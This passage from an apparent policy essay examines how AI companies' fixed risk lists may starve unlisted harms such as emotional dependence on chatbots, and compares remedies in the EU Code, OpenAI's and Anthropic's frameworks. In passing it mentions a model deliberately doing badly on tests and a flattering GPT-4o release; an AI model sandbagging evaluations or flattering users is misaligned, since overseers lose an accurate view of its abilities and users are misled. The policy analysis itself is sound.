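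Even a clear fall in work on persuasion would show only that listing a harm helps that harm. To test for crowding out, the researcher has to look at the *other* unlisted harms when a company adds something to its list. They should lose most where they depend on the same specialists as the new entry. Suppose a company adds manipulation. Work on sycophancy and emotional reliance needs similar skills, since all three involve studying how conversation affects people. Work on copyright or image abuse mostly needs different ones. If *S* is staff on the unlisted harms that share specialists with the new entry, and *D* is staff on those that don't, a simple estimate of the effect is

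(*S* after − *S* before) − (*D* after − *D* before).

If *S* goes from 10 people to 11 while *D* goes from 10 to 14, the estimate is 1 − 4 = −3. *S* has grown, but it has three fewer people than it would have if it had grown as much as *D*.

This method would miss a loss that affected both groups equally, such as a cut to the whole budget for unlisted harms. A comparison with a company that did not change its list would help detect such a loss, provided the two companies had similar trends beforehand. The researcher would also have to account for lawsuits and scandals, which can raise spending on a harm just as a company revises its framework.

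Staff numbers alone would also not show the delays that seem to have mattered most in the ChatGPT cases. For every harm, listed or not, the study should record when someone in the company first raised it in writing, when the company first formally tested for it, and whether a bad result could have stopped a launch. If companies take two years to test for unlisted harms but three months to test for equally serious listed ones, the list may be doing damage even if spending on the two eventually becomes equal.

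A company could get a clearer answer with an experiment. If it intended to test twelve unlisted harms properly within a year, it could randomly choose six to get a required test and a deadline now, then see whether staff spend fewer hours on the other six. Twelve harms are too few to detect a small effect, and managers would have to exempt any harm too urgent to leave to chance. But random selection would avoid the main problem with all the existing evidence, which is that companies list the risks they already care about.

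Getting access to the records is harder than doing the statistics. Companies treat staffing as a commercial secret, and a firm that expected an embarrassing result would have little reason to take part. An independent auditor could work with confidential records and publish only the estimates. Anthropic's policy already calls for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company follows its procedures, but the review does not cover outcomes or how the company divides its effort among harms.

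## Ways to design a list so that unlisted harms get attention

A harm can be missing from a risk list because nobody thought of it, nobody could measure it, nobody compared it with the listed risks, or it has grown since the company wrote the list. Each design below addresses only some of these causes.

Emotional dependence on chatbots is a useful test case for all of these designs. It means relying on a chatbot for company or comfort so heavily that sleep, work or relationships suffer. The harm builds up slowly and affects people one at a time, and none of the leading frameworks lists it. OpenAI had no standard test for it until October 2025.

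### Making the list longer

The simplest remedy is to add the missing harms to the list. In the earlier budget example, listing a harm doubled the weight a team gave to work on it. Suppose ten equally serious harms now share a budget of 100.

| Number of harms listed | Spent on each listed harm | Spent on each unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | – |

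When a fifth harm is added to the list, it gets more than three times as much money as before. The four harms already on the list and the five still off it lose a little. Once all ten are on the list, the team divides its money exactly as it would with no list.

The example assumes that every entry carries extra weight, but the SDGs suggest that this is often untrue. When the UN's list grew, donors barely changed how they divided their money, and few of the new targets had a figure to reach or a fund to pay for them. Similarly, OpenAI's legal list includes manipulation but sets no tiers for it.

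A company could add emotional dependence to its framework and still do nothing about it, unless it also set a threshold and wrote a test. The Sustainable Development Goals are a harsh comparison for these frameworks, though, because they cover almost everything that aid pays for, while an AI company that went from four risks to six would still have a short list. The main cost would be hiring specialists, since a good test of dependence needs clinicians and conversations that run for weeks.

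### In use: a search for risks beyond the fixed list

The EU's Code of Practice combines four fixed risks with a duty to look for others. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the Code's text kept by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the procedure:

1. **Compile.** The company lists risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on a set of examples that includes public mental health, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. It must also consider outside research and what has gone wrong with similar models.
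2. **Filter.** The company asks whether each risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, whether it would significantly affect the EU market, and whether it could spread widely. Speed, reach and irreversibility also count.
3. **Identify.** The company decides which risks are systemic and adds the four fixed ones: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
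4. **Analyse.** For every risk that remains, the company writes scenarios, runs tests, estimates probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It may release the model only if every risk is.

A company has to repeat the search before it puts a new model on the market, so it can pick up harms that have grown since the last search. Because compliance requires the search, staff also have a reason to do it when other deadlines are close.

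Emotional dependence easily passes the first step, because public mental health is among the examples and the lawsuits over ChatGPT count as evidence even for OpenAI's rivals. But it would probably fail the filter. A company could argue that much weaker models can also keep a lonely person talking for hours, so the risk isn't specific to advanced ones. The AI Office, which supervises these companies, could answer that better memory and more persuasive conversation make dependence worse, and that the Code treats a model's number of users as a source of risk. The company's argument is easier to make because the experts who chaired the drafting want the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier models.

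Campaigners and lawmakers disagreed about how open the search for risks should be. The Code's third draft, from March 2025, treated discrimination, child abuse material and similar risks as "potential considerations". Civil society groups objected in a joint letter, published by the digital rights group CDT (2025), that this replaced a process of discovery with optional selection. Members of the European Parliament and others who had negotiated the AI Act protested in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. The final Code requires companies to draw on these examples when they compile their lists.

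Once a risk is on the list, its treatment still depends on how it got there. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the drafters' explanation that they had made risk tiers mandatory only for selected risks. The final text requires measurable tiers for the four fixed risks but lets a company use different criteria for another risk it finds if tiers don't suit that risk.

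So far, the Code's fixed list of four risks has had more visible effect than its required search for others. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that no company's framework had comprehensively covered all four before the Code. But OpenAI describes a broad assessment, with advice from academics, industry and governments, that identified exactly those four. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, its compliance framework covers the same four, although the company also studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity outside that framework.

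Both companies may have considered other risks in their confidential reports to the AI Office. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish summaries only under limited conditions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company rejected emotional dependence as a risk or never considered it.

The search also makes a lot of work for the regulator, which has to check the companies' judgement. In July 2025 the drafting chairs wrote that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that constant urgent deadlines meant it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development. They asked for a foresight unit and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

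### In use: a second list for immature risks

OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for risks that don't meet all five tests for its main list. It promises to develop threat models for each entry, work on ways to measure it, and publish summaries of the findings where feasible. The company reviews the entries periodically and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether to recommend a change to the framework. An entry that comes to meet all five tests can move to the main list.

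A few entries can affect a model before then. For example, if OpenAI finds that a model deliberately does badly on tests, it can assume that the model's true ability is at the top of the plausible range.

The second list is meant to break the cycle described earlier, in which a company leaves a harm off because it has no good way to measure it, and then has no reason to fund one. Research on a harm can lead a company to list it, as Google DeepMind's work on manipulation seems to have done. OpenAI's 2026 legal framework also has tiers for abilities that were on its research list a year earlier, but most of those tiers are still exploratory, and the EU Code may have prompted them.

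The research list has no deadlines and no guaranteed budget, so a risk can stay on it indefinitely. It also depends on staff to do the research. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI never put emotional dependence on its second list, although it arguably could have. If dependence led to grave injury for one in 100,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in early 2025, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Nobody knows whether the true rate is close to that. The harm would still fail the test of speed, but the second list doesn't require passing that test. OpenAI instead studies emotional well-being outside the framework, where no rule requires the findings to go to the Safety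 Advisory Group for a decision.

### In use: publishing how the company chose

Anthropic must state in each Risk Report the criteria it used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. This requirement is meant to address omissions that nobody has justified. It takes little work and lets outsiders dispute the criteria as well as the results.

Anthropic's policy covers only the most extreme harms, which rules out emotional dependence from the start. Readers can infer that reason, but Anthropic does not have to name the harms it rejected, so outsiders cannot check whether it ever compared dependence with other harms.

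SaferAI proposes a much stricter rule in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Developers would start from published catalogues of AI risks. They could exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they would have to document the reason. Emotional dependence would almost certainly stay in, but so would a great many other harms, which brings back the problem of the very long list.

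A company could instead publish the main harms it considered but left off its list, with a sentence on the criterion each one failed. Writing this would take a few days. The greater drawback is legal, since a lawyer for an injured user could use the record as evidence that the company knew about a harm and chose not to test for it.

### In use: revising the list after an incident

Under the EU Code, companies must watch for serious incidents involving their models, using sources such as users' complaints, police reports and the press. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

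| Harm in which the model played a part | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, even indirectly. The company must use what it learns the next time it searches for risks. If an incident or near miss suggests that a risk is unacceptable, the company must reassess its whole framework without waiting for the annual review.

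Under this design, a company must report a death even if it never listed the danger that caused it. This makes the design a good way to compensate for an outdated list.

Incidents can change what companies do. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced monitoring rules under which staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. But the break-in involved a listed risk. After the ChatGPT cases, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance but did not change its list of severe risks.

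If a company suspected that its chatbot had contributed to a suicide, it would have to report it within ten days. For a psychotic episode, it would have 15 days. But someone who gradually stops seeing friends over a year may never have anything a doctor or journalist would call an incident. Only data on ordinary use could reveal this withdrawal. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office discussed with companies how to use such data in assessing risks.

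The obvious cost is that somebody usually has to be hurt first. Incidents also favour dramatic harms, which people already tend to overestimate.

### Proposed: testing without a list

Campos and colleagues propose that both company staff and outsiders do open-ended red-teaming before release, with a systematic method, enough time and proper access to the model. They would sort their findings in stages, giving minor oddities a quick look and findings that seem serious a full analysis of how they could lead to harm. The company would promise not to suppress outsiders' findings.

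This is the only design aimed mainly at harms that nobody has thought of. The experiments with auditors' checklists give it some indirect support.

Few companies have committed to anything like it. In its 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI promised to search continually for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), which compares eight developers, OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to red-teaming and rewards for reporting flaws. Meta came closer, with expert workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes and new tests for any they identify. The EU Code requires open-ended testing, but only for analysing a risk the company has already identified, so the testing may reveal a new route to a cyberattack and still miss a different kind of harm.

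Campos and colleagues want developers to do most risk work before the final training run, but this testing needs the finished model, so it happens in the weeks when pressure to launch is greatest. Short test sessions are also a poor way to find emotional dependence, which takes weeks to develop and mostly affects people unlike professional testers.

Even so, early testing did find a hint of emotional reliance. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which Campos and colleagues recommend as a good foundation for open-ended testing, OpenAI reported that some early users had spoken to the model as if they were forming a bond with it. OpenAI said the subject needed more investigation and did investigate, but it took 14 months to add emotional reliance to its standard tests.

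### Proposed: reviewers who look for omissions

Anthropic's policy already has outside experts review some Risk Reports. They must judge whether a report has enough information to assess "the identified risks", whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree, and how Anthropic could reduce the identified risks further. Reviewers may publish any concerns except confidential details, so they could point out a missing harm, but the policy doesn't require them to look for one. The review is compulsory only if the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has withheld important information from the public version.

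In a review of omissions, reviewers would also ask which harms the company should have assessed but didn't. Even experienced mechanics in the fault-tree experiments overlooked most of what was missing from the tree, and reviewers who begin with the company's list will probably make the same mistake. Reviewers should therefore write their own list before reading the company's and then compare the two, though nobody has tested this on AI companies.

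Reviewers' backgrounds affect whether they would catch emotional dependence. Anthropic looks for people with experience testing models for dangerous abilities, who may know a lot about pathogens but little about loneliness. A psychiatrist would probably raise dependence quickly. The main difficulty is finding such people, because Anthropic also excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company and wants reviewers who don't depend on AI companies for their income.

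### Proposed: published spending with a minimum for unlisted work

A company could commit to spending a minimum amount of staff time, computing power and money on unlisted harms. None of the other designs guarantees that anyone has time to work on them. Each year the company would publish how it divided these resources among the listed risks, with a separate line for everything else, and an auditor would check the figures. The nearest existing rule is in the EU Code, under which managers are to give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money and computing power. The rule sets no amounts and doesn't require anyone to publish what was allocated.

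In the earlier budget example, the list left only 2 out of 10 for unlisted work. Reserving at least 30 per cent of the budget for that work would raise its share to 3 out of 10.

| If listed work is really worth | Total value without a minimum | Total value with a 30% minimum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as unlisted work | √8 + √2 = 4.24 | √7 + √3 = 4.38 | +3.2% |
| Twice as much | 2√8 + √2 = 7.07 | 2√7 + √3 = 7.02 | −0.7% |

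If the list gave the listed work too much weight, the minimum recovers more than half of what the team lost. If the list was right, the team loses less than 1 per cent by keeping the minimum. The exact figures depend on the square roots, but where each kind of work has diminishing returns, a modest minimum protects against a bad list and sacrifices little if the list is good. A company already short of specialists would lose more by setting one.

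The best evidence for publishing the figures comes from aid, where researchers could test whether the MDGs moved money only because donors disclosed their spending. But labels can mislead, as when donors' vaguely described planning projects were classified under peace and justice. An AI company could similarly count ordinary product improvements as work on unlisted harms. Managers might also do no more than the minimum requires.

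A spending rule would fund a team whose job includes finding harms such as emotional dependence. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to keep hard-to-measure work in separate jobs suggests that this team should have no part in the required tests.

### Whether anyone can enforce an open-ended duty

Critics of these designs can object that a duty to look for other risks is too vague to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company tested for cyberattacks, but would find it much harder to prove that the company should have thought of some other risk and didn't. A company could also satisfy the rule with one perfunctory meeting a year. CSET makes a related complaint about the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify what that means in practice. Vagueness can also hurt careful companies, which may spend heavily on remote dangers because they can't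 tell when they have done enough.

A regulator can enforce the steps of a search for risks without knowing what the search should find. The EU Code requires companies to describe how they identified risks and to keep track of their key decisions. The AI Office can therefore ask a company whether public mental health was on its first list, which evidence it consulted, and, if it dropped the subject, why. It can also compare companies. If one developer of a popular chatbot treats emotional dependence as a systemic risk and another doesn't, the second should be able to explain why.

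Open-ended duties work only if somebody reads the companies' answers. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them, and a company can follow every step without much thought. Still, open-ended duties, like vaguer development goals, should draw less effort away from other work than exact ones do.

### Acting on a harm once someone has noticed it

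The table compares how each design would handle emotional dependence.

| Design | Status | When it could catch the harm | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list | Tried in the SDGs | Before release | No test or money behind the entry |
| Search beyond a fixed list | In use: EU Code | Before release | The company says the harm isn't specific to advanced models |
| Second list | In use: OpenAI | Before release | The company never adds the harm, or leaves it there for years |
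| Published criteria | In use: Anthropic | When outsiders read them | The harm doesn't count as catastrophic |
| Revision after incidents | In use: EU Code | After a death or serious illness | The damage is too gradual to count as an incident |
| Open-ended testing | Mostly proposed | Before release | Sessions are too short, or nobody follows up |
| Review of omissions | Proposed | When reviewers report | The reviewers have the wrong expertise |
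| Spending minimum | Proposed | Whenever the team looks | The company relabels other work |

Open-ended testing and outside review are good ways to find unlisted harms, but neither obliges a company to do much about them. A second list can create that obligation if every entry has a named person in charge, some money from the spending minimum, and a date by which the company must either write a test or publish its reasons for not doing so. No company yet combines these measures.

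If OpenAI had put emotional dependence on such a list in August 2024, when it reported the first signs, and had set a six-month deadline for a test, it would have had one by February 2025. That is eight months earlier than it did, and two months before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. The first test might have been poor. OpenAI might also have ignored a bad result, but someone would have had to decide to do so before the launch.
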